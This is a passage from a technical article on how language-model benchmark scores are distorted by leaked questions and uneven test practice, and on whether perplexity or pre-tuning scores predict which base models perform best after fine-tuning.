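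Leaked test questions are a different problem, because memorised answers may help only with the leaked questions, whereas practice at a type of question helps with new ones too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for memorised questions by letting four base models keep writing after they had answered. Given one problem from HumanEval, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then wrote out the next four problems in the test, including the reference solutions and a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first place to last.

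The lower figure doesn't measure ERNIE's ability, because ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked questions without the leak. It reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K questions. With those counted as wrong, its score fell from 91.2 to 17.2 out of a possible 19.9, so it got about 86% of the remaining questions right. That could be real skill, or ERNIE may have memorised more questions than it reproduced.

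### Giving every model the same practice

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't measure how much practice a model has had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model a large amount of the same practice. They took 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and split them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, technical reports had begun to mention instruction data in pre-training. They estimated the computing used to train each model as $C \approx 6PD$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, and fitted this formula to the scores:

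$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - \log c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $c_e$ is the amount of computing at which scores start to rise above guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computing.

Before any tuning, the newer models' lead over older ones was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and separately on about 600,000 maths problems. The gap shrank to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from the tuning, and some that had scored at guessing level rose by more than ten points.

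Models trained with more computing still scored much higher after the tuning, so it had not erased the real differences between them. The formula also explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94%. The researchers also created a gap on purpose by tuning copies of the older models, which put the copies 9 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22 ahead on GSM8K. They then tuned both groups, which reduced each gap to 0.6 points.

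Another experiment helps separate the effects of practice from those of leaked questions. The researchers scored the same questions both by comparing the probabilities of the full answers and by listing the options under letters.

| Test | Gap between newer and older models, full answers | Gap, lettered options | Gap, lettered options after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
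| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The newer models' advantage seems to have been mostly skill at answering lettered questions, since they were clearly ahead only with lettered options and before tuning. If they had memorised the questions, they should have been ahead without lettered options too.

The same correction changed comparisons between model families. Before tuning, every Pythia model scored no better than guessing, and Qwen 1.5 looked much better than both Pythia and Llama 2. Pythia's training data probably contained few test-like questions, whereas Qwen's included instruction data. After tuning, scores in all three families followed nearly the same trend with training compute. Across all 56 models, tuning changed a model's MMLU rank by 4.8 places on average and by 16 at most.

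One family can still be a better choice than another, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models trained with the same amount of computing, while most people choosing a model have a limit on its size. Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, and by the formula above the two took similar amounts of computing to train (6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama 3 8B, and 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B). Anyone whose hardware can only run an 8-billion-parameter model benefits a great deal from Llama 3's longer training.

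The correction worked less well on some harder tests. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. The tuning data had mostly four options, and when the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four as well, the correction reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. The newer models also kept a small lead on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The maths tuning data may also have been a poor match for the test, or newer models may really have become better at hard mathematics.

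### Sudden gains with scale

Researchers have often found that models score no better than guessing on a test until they pass a certain size, after which scores rise quickly, a pattern they call emergence.

Much of this pattern also disappeared after tuning. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² training operations, roughly what Pythia 6.9B used. After tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰, close to what Pythia 410M used. A linear fit to the logarithm of training compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before tuning and 95% after. GSM8K showed a similar shift, although tuning on hundreds of thousands of maths problems may teach some mathematics as well as the format.

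The sudden rise on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with a smoother score based on the models' probabilities. Some researchers had blamed emergence on accuracy, because it gives no credit to a model that is getting closer to the right answer. Scoring the full answers instead of their letters made the rise more gradual. At least on MMLU, many small models seem to have had usable knowledge that didn't show in the lettered format.

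### Train-before-test on 24 benchmarks

Equal practice removed the advantage of newer models on a few tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, asked whether it also makes different benchmarks agree about which models are better. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They chose 24 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training examples, including tests of grammar, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine.
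2. They chose 61 models with at most 14 billion parameters. Of these, 37 were base models and 24 were instruction-tuned.
3. They tuned every model separately for every benchmark, using that benchmark's own training set and LoRA at rank 8. They tried three learning rates (how far the weights move at each step) and kept the checkpoint that did best on separate validation questions. That made 61 × 24 = 1,464 tuned models.
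4. They tested each tuned model with no examples in the prompt and ranked the 61 models on each benchmark. They then calculated Kendall's tau for all 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52 with direct evaluation, which tests models as released, and 0.76 after tuning. Pairwise accuracy therefore rose from 76% to 88%. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, and two typical benchmarks ranked roughly 440 of these differently before tuning and 220 after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

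NQ-Open, a set of factual questions with short written answers, changed the most. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The tau between the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Before equal preparation, choosing the wrong maths test could therefore have misled even a developer who cared only about mathematics.

Putting five solved examples in the prompt, without any tuning, raised the average tau to 0.61. This increase was a little over a third of the improvement from tuning. Few-shot scores were also the better guide for FLAN and GPT-3, but here they clearly could not replace training.

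These figures compare tuned scores on one benchmark with tuned scores on another, so they don't measure how well a model's score as released predicts its tuned score. They do support choosing a model by tuning the candidates on one task, since the winner will probably also do well after tuning on another. People without the resources to do this can use LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard that ranks models after the same tuning. Someone who plans to use a model as released should still look at direct evaluation.

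The choice of benchmarks may have slightly inflated the result. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, did not improve with tuning. Including them might have lowered the agreement after tuning, but five extra benchmarks would not undo a gain in 274 pairs.

### Perplexity before tuning

The study also tested a predictor that needs no tuning. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles, StackExchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025, so that no model could have trained on them. They measured each model's bits per byte on this text before tuning and compared the resulting ranking with the benchmark rankings after tuning.

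For base models, the average tau was 0.78, which is a pairwise accuracy of 89%. That is about as good as the agreement between two benchmarks after tuning, and it takes much less work to get. For instruction-tuned models, the average tau was only 0.51, or about 75%.

Instruction tuning weakens the link because it teaches a model to write answers, which tends to make it worse at predicting ordinary text even as its benchmark scores improve. How much worse depends on how it is tuned. Suppose base model A needs 0.80 bits per byte and base model B needs 0.85. Heavy tuning might raise A to 0.95, while light tuning might raise B only to 0.88. B would then predict text better than A, although A may still be the better model to tune further.

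Part of the difference may come from the range of model sizes in each group. The base models include the GPT-2 and Pythia families, which have no instruction-tuned versions in the study and supply all the models below half a billion parameters. The instruction-tuned group therefore covers a narrower range of sizes, which would probably have lowered its tau even if instruction tuning had no effect on perplexity.

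The researchers left the Gemma models out of these results because the testing program measured them incorrectly. It gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B a score of 18.7 bits per byte on Wikipedia, though assigning equal probability to all 256 possible byte values would score only 8. Gemma needs a special marker at the start of every input, and the program left it out when it split long documents into pieces. Anyone using perplexity to choose a model should check for errors like this.

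### A single factor behind the scores

If benchmarks rank models in much the same order, one number per model should be enough to reproduce most of the scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, a method that looks for the few underlying quantities that account for as much of the variation in a table as possible. With a single component, the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ is approximately

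$$s_{ij} \approx m_j + a_i b_j$$

where $m_j$ is the average score on the benchmark, $a_i$ is the model's overall strength, and $b_j$ is how strongly the benchmark responds to that strength. If this were exact and every $b_j$ were positive, all the benchmarks would rank the models identically.

The first component explained 70% of the variation in released scores and 86% after tuning. Among the Qwen models alone, that share rose from 74% to 93%. Models trained with more compute generally had higher values of $a_i$, at least among those with published training-token counts. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that some of the other components in released scores reflect uneven practice at particular tests.

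The published scores of newer models also vary along a few main dimensions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected published scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. In the part of the data with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one component that explained about half the variation and a second that explained less. Models high on the second component did well at tasks such as operating a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and tests and handled missing scores differently.

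Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component. One deep ability may help with everything, or developers may improve many separate abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. Train-before-test makes uneven practice a less likely cause of the pattern. It can't fully settle which explanation is right, because a larger training run usually contains more of everything, so separate abilities could still improve together. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang also leaves the nature of the factor open and lists data quality and model design as other possible influences.

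### Models of similar size

As in the invented example with four models, a wide range of sizes may account for much of the agreement. The set runs from Pythia 70M to Qwen2.5 14B. Epoch AI makes a similar point about time, noting that benchmarks agree more when they cover models released years apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within narrow ranges of size:

| Parameters (billions) | Tau, as released | Tau after tuning | Pairwise accuracy after tuning |
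|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 82.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 78% |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 85% |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 71% |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 64% |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 71.5% |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 | 88% |

Tuning helped in every size range, but benchmarks agreed much less when only models of similar size were compared. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a popular size, the ranking on one benchmark matched the order on another for only 64% of model pairs, even after equal preparation. Agreement was higher below one billion parameters and from 2 to 3 billion, perhaps because models in those ranges still differed a lot in how long they had been trained. Some ranges contain only slightly more than five models, so the individual figures are rough.

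Two of the families make the cause fairly clear. The eight Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens, but the largest used about 170 times as much computing as the smallest. Their tau rose from 0.25 to 0.88 with tuning. The seven Yi models all used similar amounts of computing, within a factor of two, and their tau rose only from 0.25 to 0.30. Tuning removes differences in test preparation, so the differences that remain come mostly from computing. When models barely differ in computing, little remains for the benchmarks to rank consistently.

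The perplexity result has the same weakness, because the study doesn't report it separately for any size range. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* is a harder test, because all 50 of its models are the same size.

The tests were also narrow. For 22 of the 24 benchmarks, the program compared the probabilities each model assigned to given answers, and the models wrote their own answers only on GSM8K and NQ-Open. No benchmark tested programming or required long reasoning. The tuning was light, with LoRA at rank 8 and at most 50,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some models may not have fully adapted to the tests, which would explain part of the remaining disagreement. Light tuning on one benchmark also differs greatly from training on billions of tokens of medical text, so the ranking might not hold for developers who do that.

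### Preparation without a training set

Train-before-test needs training examples, and many current benchmarks have none. Substitute training data may not match the test well. MMLU's official training data, for instance, is largely reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. The choice of training data matters even more for reasoning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* tuned one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning collections, and the model's MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

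The same study replaces the training set with reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves, without their answers. It has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer and earns a reward when it gets the answer right. This mainly teaches it the expected form.
2. The model writes 32 answers to each test question. The program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. If 14 attempts say 12, ten say 15 and the rest are scattered, the 14 earn the reward.

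The majority answer can be wrong, and the reward then reinforces the error. The first stage makes this less likely. When the researchers skipped it on a clinical benchmark with four possible diagnoses, a small Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time.

The method made rankings agree about as well as supervised tuning does, raising the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91. To check that the models were not just adapting to particular questions, the researchers trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were nearly the same. The clinical benchmark has no training set, and the runs on it used four labelled cases instead of one. Gemma 3 1B rose from 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 42.3%, and the medical model MedGemma 4B rose from 69.4% to 86%. The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters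 reached about the level of human doctors.

Other teams had trained variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reason about mathematics, and reported that they scored an average of 27 points above the base model. Surprisingly, this gap almost disappeared after every model had been through the two stages. Similarly, on MATH500, the base Llama 3.2 3B model rose from 0.6 to 40.5, while a reasoning-trained variant went from a reported 50.0 to 46.3. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger teacher model, kept its lead.

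The researchers conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. This may well be true of a score like 0.6, which looks like a formatting failure. But the preparation was reinforcement learning on maths problems, much like the training some of the variants had already received, so it could also have improved the base model's reasoning. In addition, the scores before preparation came from other papers, which used different test settings. The safer conclusion is that a base model can catch up quickly, which matters to anyone planning to train it further.

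The two-stage method takes longer than a direct test but much less time than supervised tuning on a large maths collection. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a direct test took 19 minutes on the researchers' hardware. The two-stage method, including the test, took 6.6 times as long, and supervised tuning took 32 times as long. The method still can't be used for programming, because two correct programs rarely look the same and a majority vote therefore can't identify which ones work.

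## Choosing between base models of the same size

In the train-before-test study, base models' perplexity agreed well with their benchmark scores after tuning (average tau of 0.78), but the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Experiments that hold size constant find much weaker agreement, and in one of them lower perplexity went with worse scores after tuning.

### Fifty versions of one model

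In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues continued the pre-training of a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways. Thirty-five of the resulting versions combine seven training objectives with five learning rates, and the study also varied the training data. A training objective is the exercise the model practises, such as predicting the next token or filling in gaps in a text.

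The researchers then fine-tuned every version on three groups of tasks: commonsense reasoning, closed-book questions (which the model must answer from memory), and retrieval questions (where the prompt includes passages that should contain the answer). The 50 versions form 1,225 pairs. For each pair, the researchers used a predictor to guess which version would do better after tuning.

| Measurement before tuning | Pairs it called correctly | Equivalent tau |
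|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% to 38% | −0.34 to −0.24 |
| Few-shot commonsense score, for tuned commonsense | 57% | 0.14 |
| Few-shot closed-book score, for tuned closed-book questions | 47% | −0.06 |
| Few-shot retrieval score | about 70% to 77% | 0.40 to 0.54 |
| Learned combination of measurements | about 75% | about 0.5 |

Ordinary perplexity did worse than chance. Picking the version with the worse perplexity would have been right in 62% to 67% of pairs. This is unlikely to be bad luck. The pairs overlap, since each version appears in 49 of them, but even so, a useless predictor tested on 50 unrelated models would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. The few-shot scores of 57% and 47% fall within that range, so they can't be distinguished from guessing.

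Few-shot scores were a good guide for FLAN and for comparing GPT-3 with T5, but those comparisons involved large differences in ability, or models that could not show any ability without examples. In this comparison of base models of the same size, few-shot scores were almost useless as a guide, even on the tasks the developer cares about.

Retrieval questions did surprisingly better than closed-book questions. Zeng and colleagues' models are small, so they probably knew few of the closed-book answers, and 50 low scores close together are hard to rank. A retrieval question puts the answer in the prompt, so a small model can get it right without already knowing the fact, and the question tests whether the model can use what it has just read. Fine-tuning may depend more on that skill than on how many facts a model can recall. This would explain the pattern, but the pair accuracies alone can't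 confirm it.

### Filling gaps, and combining the measurements

The study also tried a different kind of perplexity. Span corruption removes a few short stretches of a text and asks the model to supply them. From "The nurse washed her hands before changing the dressing", the program might remove "her hands" and "changing", mark the two gaps, and then compute how probable the model finds the missing words. With $\tilde{x}$ for the text with gaps and $y_1, \dots, y_M$ for the missing tokens,

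$$\text{PPL}_{\text{span}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p(y_j \mid \tilde{x}, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})\right)$$

This measure is calculated like ordinary perplexity, except that the input includes the text after each gap and the average covers only the missing tokens. It predicted results after tuning considerably better than ordinary perplexity did.

Span-corruption perplexity may work less well on other models. Only some of the 50 versions were trained to fill gaps in text. If that training happens to help with fine-tuning, the measurement could work partly by distinguishing the versions that had it. Most downloadable base models were trained only to predict the next token, so the measurement would have to work for some other reason on them.

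The learned combination predicts the better version in each pair from both versions' perplexities and few-shot scores, which it learns to weight using pairs whose tuned results are already known. It still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong. According to the abstract, the new predictors cut the error rate by more than half, but that is relative to ordinary perplexity, which was wrong in 62% to 67% of pairs. Relative to simply reversing perplexity's predictions, the reduction is between a quarter and a third. The combination is also not much more accurate than few-shot retrieval questions alone, and it needs results from many fine-tuned models to learn from.

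Most of the remaining errors came from pairs whose tuned scores were close. Pairwise accuracy counts every mistake equally, so it understates how useful such a predictor would be in practice, where choosing the model that scores a fifth of a point lower makes almost no difference.

### Nine mixtures of training data

Developers rarely choose among training objectives, but they do have to choose what text to train on. They often do this by training small models on different mixtures of text and comparing their benchmark scores before any tuning. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tested whether those scores predict performance after supervised fine-tuning.

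The researchers trained models with 240 million and one billion parameters on nine data mixtures. The web text in each mixture came from one of three collections: RefinedWeb, which is only lightly filtered; FineWeb-Edu, which keeps educational pages; or DCLM, which uses a model to score quality. Web text made up 65%, 45% or 25% of the mixture, and computer code and reference material made up the rest. All 18 models then went through supervised fine-tuning on the same collection of instructions. For each of 20 benchmarks, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the nine scores before tuning and the nine after it.

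The average correlation was 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger ones. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution both before and after tuning, a correlation $r$ corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

which gives 66% and 70%. Scores before tuning are then some help, and more than they were for Zeng and colleagues' commonsense or closed-book tasks. The averages hide a very wide range, however:

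| Benchmark | Questions | r, 240 million | r, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 10,042 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2,376 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 1,954 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 1,267 | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| MNLI (does a statement follow from another?) | 9,815 | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 638 | −0.07 | −0.43 |

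Fan and colleagues recommend commonsense and science tests for early decisions and advise against tests such as WiC, MultiRC and MNLI. They suggest that tuning reorganises how models handle subtle points of language.

Sampling noise could explain some of the low correlations. A score on WiC's 638 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, the level expected from guessing. If the nine mixtures truly differ by only a point or two on that test, chance would determine much of their order both before and after tuning. HellaSwag has many more questions, so its standard error is only half a point. Instruction tuning also hardly changed HellaSwag scores in FLAN, because continuing a passage is what a base model already does, and the order of models is easier to predict when tuning changes their scores so little.

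The MNLI result can't be due to a shortage of questions, because MNLI has nearly 10,000. A model that cannot do the task at all may still favour one answer, such as "yes, it follows", and its score then depends on how often that answer is right. Tuning can easily change which answer it favours. This is a guess about these particular models, but it would fit the improvement from −0.34 to 0.53 with size.

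### How little nine models settle

A correlation calculated from nine points is very imprecise. The usual way to find its margin of error is to convert $r$ into a quantity whose error is roughly bell-shaped:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{95% interval: } z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a benchmark with a correlation of 0.59, the average for the larger models, $z$ is 0.68, and with nine mixtures the margin is 1.96/√6 = 0.80. The interval for $z$ therefore runs from −0.12 to 1.48, which corresponds to correlations from −0.12 to 0.90. The true correlation could be anything from about zero to very strong.

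With only nine points, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from zero. Nine of the 20 benchmarks meet this threshold at each size, and six meet it at both: HellaSwag, PIQA, COPA, BoolQ, ARC-Easy and CB. None of the negative correlations is close to significant, so there is no good evidence that a high score on WiC or WinoGrande is a bad sign. MNLI's apparent recovery with size could also be chance. HellaSwag has the clearest correlation, with an interval from 0.95 to almost 1.

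Averaging the correlations over 20 benchmarks reduces noise, but less than it would if the benchmarks didn't all use the same nine mixtures. A mixture that happened to produce an unusually good or bad model would affect many of the correlations together. The increase from 0.49 to 0.59 is therefore weak evidence that prediction gets easier as models grow.

All of these figures compare scores on a benchmark before tuning with scores on the same benchmark afterwards. Someone who wants a model that is good at science in general would also want a high score on one science test before tuning to predict high scores on other science tests after it. Across the four science benchmarks, that correlation averaged −0.15 for the smaller models and 0.25 for the larger ones.

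Training data chosen using small models may not suit bigger ones. Mixtures with FineWeb-Edu beat those with RefinedWeb by 5.0 points on tests like MNLI at 240 million parameters, but lost by 4.4 points at a billion. The web text may not be the only cause, because the RefinedWeb mixtures also used a different collection of code.

### Six models of about 30 billion parameters

Both studies used models far smaller than the ones most developers tune, and trained them specially for the experiment. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the company Xinxu AI, compares models that actually compete with each other. They built one of these models, 801-30B-A3B, and also chose the tests and the tuning data, so they had an interest in the outcome.

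Six base models were tuned on the same 6.33 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction following. Each model has between 26 and 35 billion parameters but uses only three or four billion of them to process each token. After tuning, the models were tested on 13 widely used general benchmarks, which overlap only partly with the 13 used before tuning, and on five specialised ones. The specialised benchmarks cover long documents, factual knowledge and learning from material in the prompt.

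| Base model | Before tuning | After tuning, general tests | After tuning, specialised tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.67 | 83.76 | 20.54 |
| 801-30B-A3B | 73.13 | 81.34 | 28.70 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B | 73.07 | 79.88 | 10.54 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 68.49 | 78.82 | 13.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.16 | 78.27 | 11.36 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 55.73 | 63.48 | 10.72 |

On the average of the 13 general tests, the six models ranked in the same order after tuning as before. This is the best result for the transfer assumption at a fixed size. It was partly luck, because 801 had led Nemotron-3.5-Lightning by only 0.06 points before tuning. Averaging also helped a lot, because it evens out differences on individual tests, some of which come from how well a base model handles a particular format. On the mathematics test MATH-500 alone, for example, 801 rose from fifth of the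 six before tuning, with 73.2, to joint first after it, with 98.4, and only eight of the 15 pairs of models kept their order.

On the specialised tests, 11 of the 15 pairs (73%) kept the order they had before tuning. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning fell from third to last, and 801 overtook Qwen3.5, mainly because it scored 34.5 on a test of factual questions where no other model exceeded 12. The authors had filtered 801's training data to remove documents that overlapped with an earlier version of that test, but the filter looked for matching runs of eight words, so it could have missed reworded questions. Even without 801, three of the ten pairs among the other five models change places, although four of those models are within three points of one another.

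Tuning may not have caused these changes. The comparison includes no specialised test results for the base models, so the models could have differed in this way from the start. It does show that an average over general tests is a poor guide to abilities that those tests leave out. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes an alternative predictor called RuDE, likewise finds that base models' scores on knowledge tests correlate only weakly with tuned results on open-ended health questions.

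### Why perplexity can work across sizes and fail within one

A relationship looks weaker among cases that are all similar, a statistical effect called restricted range. This partly explains why tau is 0.78 across many sizes but pairwise accuracy is below 40% at a single size.

Suppose a measurement taken before tuning predicts the tuned score with a typical error of two points, and that the error is just as large for small models as for big ones. If the predicted scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and the errors have a standard deviation of $e$, and the two are unrelated, then the correlation between predicted and actual scores is

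$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

The predicted scores might have a standard deviation of ten points among models of very different sizes, and one point among models of the same size. The pairwise accuracies below use the same conversion as before.

| Models compared | s | e | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many sizes | 10 | 2 | 0.98 | 94% |
| One size | 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 65% |

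The measurement has an error of two points in both rows, so it can distinguish a strong model from a weak one but can't reliably rank models that differ by one point.

*No Second Run* lists scores before and after tuning for 23 checkpoints from the pre-training of one model, 801. Among the 13 earlier checkpoints, whose base scores ran from 58.7 to 61.4, the checkpoint with the higher base score also scored higher after tuning in 80% of pairs, excluding ties. Among the ten later ones, whose base scores covered less than half that range, from 64.1 to 65.3, the figure was 68%. The earlier checkpoints also had two passes through the tuning data and the later ones only one, so the narrower range may not be the only cause of the drop.

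Restricted range cannot explain all of Zeng and colleagues' result, though. It pulls a good predictor's accuracy down towards 50%, and ordinary perplexity was well below that. Something else must have made models with worse perplexity score better after tuning.

The variety of training objectives is an obvious candidate. A version that practised only next-token prediction had trained for exactly what ordinary perplexity measures. A version that spent some of its training filling gaps had less of that practice, so its perplexity could be worse even if it had learned just as much. Here is an invented example with two versions of each kind:

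| Version | Exercise | Perplexity | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | next token | 8.0 | 62 |
| B | next token | 8.5 | 60 |
| C | filling gaps | 10.0 | 66 |
| D | filling gaps | 10.5 | 64 |

Choosing the version with lower perplexity gives the right answer for both pairs that had the same training exercise (A over B, and C over D), but the wrong answer for all four pairs that had different exercises. It is therefore right for two of the six pairs, or 33%.

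The study's full results show the same reversal between models trained with the same objective. For each of the seven objectives, the version with the highest learning rate had worse perplexity than the version with the lowest, but scored better on commonsense tasks after tuning. Choosing by perplexity can therefore favour the wrong model even when both learned by predicting the next token, as nearly all available base models did.

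It isn't clear why. A high learning rate moves the weights further from where they started, so the model may learn more from the extra 100 billion tokens. It also keeps the weights moving around a good solution instead of settling into it, which raises perplexity. Fine-tuning takes much smaller steps, which might let the weights settle. That would remove the rise in perplexity and keep what the model had learned, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. Developers use different learning rates and lower them by different amounts towards the end of pre-training, so public base models could have the same problem even though they share an objective.

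A small distortion from the learning rate would hardly have shown up in the train-before-test study, because a model with a hundred times as many parameters improves so much in both perplexity and tuned scores that the distortion cannot change the order.

### When the choice matters less

Fine-tuning may shrink the differences between models. *No Second Run* shows this among its five strongest models, whose averages spanned 10.5 points before tuning and 5.5 on the general tests after it. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) found a more extreme case in models from federated training, where many computers train a shared model without pooling their data. The models differed substantially in perplexity, but these differences largely disappeared once the researchers had fine-tuned all the weights on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Perplexity had no clear correlation with the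 tuned results because there was little difference left to predict, so choosing the wrong model would have made little difference on those tasks.

Larger gaps between base models tend to persist after tuning. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) gave three base models the same tuning, on 16.8 billion tokens, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix real software faults. The tuned models scored 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2. The developers' own tuned versions, made with three different recipes, ranked in the same order, with scores of 38.8, 60.5 and 69.2. Three measurements of the base models before tuning, one of them in bits per byte, also gave this order. A random guess would order three models correctly one time in six, so this is only modest support for such measurements, but the choice of base model evidently mattered a great deal. Zeng and colleagues' results do not mean that any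 base model will do.

Which model is better can also depend on how much fine-tuning a developer plans to do, so a short trial can be misleading. *No Second Run* compared 801 and Qwen3-30B-A3B through the same fine-tuning on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly. Qwen3 led 40.0 to 31.3 after 55 steps, but 801 was ahead at every shared checkpoint from step 697 and finished at 48.7 against 46.3.

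For checkpoints of a single model, the amount of pre-training predicted the tuned score better than any benchmark did. Among the ten later checkpoints of 801, the one with more pre-training had the higher tuned score in 43 of 45 pairs. The one with the higher base score also had the higher tuned score in only 30 of the 44 pairs where the base scores differed. Between steps 123,000 and 210,000, the base score stayed around 61 and training seemed to have stalled, but the tuned score rose from 65.3 to 66.8. The upward trend is clear, although the smallest differences may be noise because each checkpoint was tuned only once.

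## How longer pre-training can make a model harder to tune

Among the later checkpoints of 801, more pre-training almost always led to a better model after tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case where it led to a worse one. They took checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, and tuned each one on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with human ratings of the answers. Before tuning, scores rose up to the last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens. After tuning, that checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and 2% lower on ARC than the one at 2.3 trillion tokens. It did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pre-training.

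Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the drop was only 2% or 3%. They chose the best learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so the later one didn't do worse just because the learning rate suited the earlier one. But all the checkpoints came from a single pre-training run, and performance might start to fall at a different point in another run.

The damage also depended on the tuning. When the researchers taught the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on those questions kept improving with longer pre-training. But the later checkpoints lost more of their other abilities and ended up scoring below the earlier ones on PIQA.

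### Adding noise to the weights

Springer and colleagues' explanation is that longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. To test this without the complications of fine-tuning, they trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added a random number to every weight:

$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2 \Sigma)$$

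Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\gamma$ sets the size of the noise, and $\Sigma$ scales the noise to the spread the weights had before training began. The researchers measured perplexity on web text before and after adding the noise. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer.

A standard approximation helps to show what is going on. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use it for fine-tuning, but it applies to any small change $\Delta$ in the weights:

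$$\mathcal{L}(\theta + \Delta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{2}\|\Delta\|^2 \kappa$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the pre-training loss, $\|\Delta\|$ is the distance the weights move, and $\kappa$ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards in the direction of that move. The damage is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the distance.

Longer pre-training lowers the loss but seems to raise the curvature. In this table, which uses invented numbers, each doubling of the training data brings a smaller improvement, while the damage from noise doubles every time.

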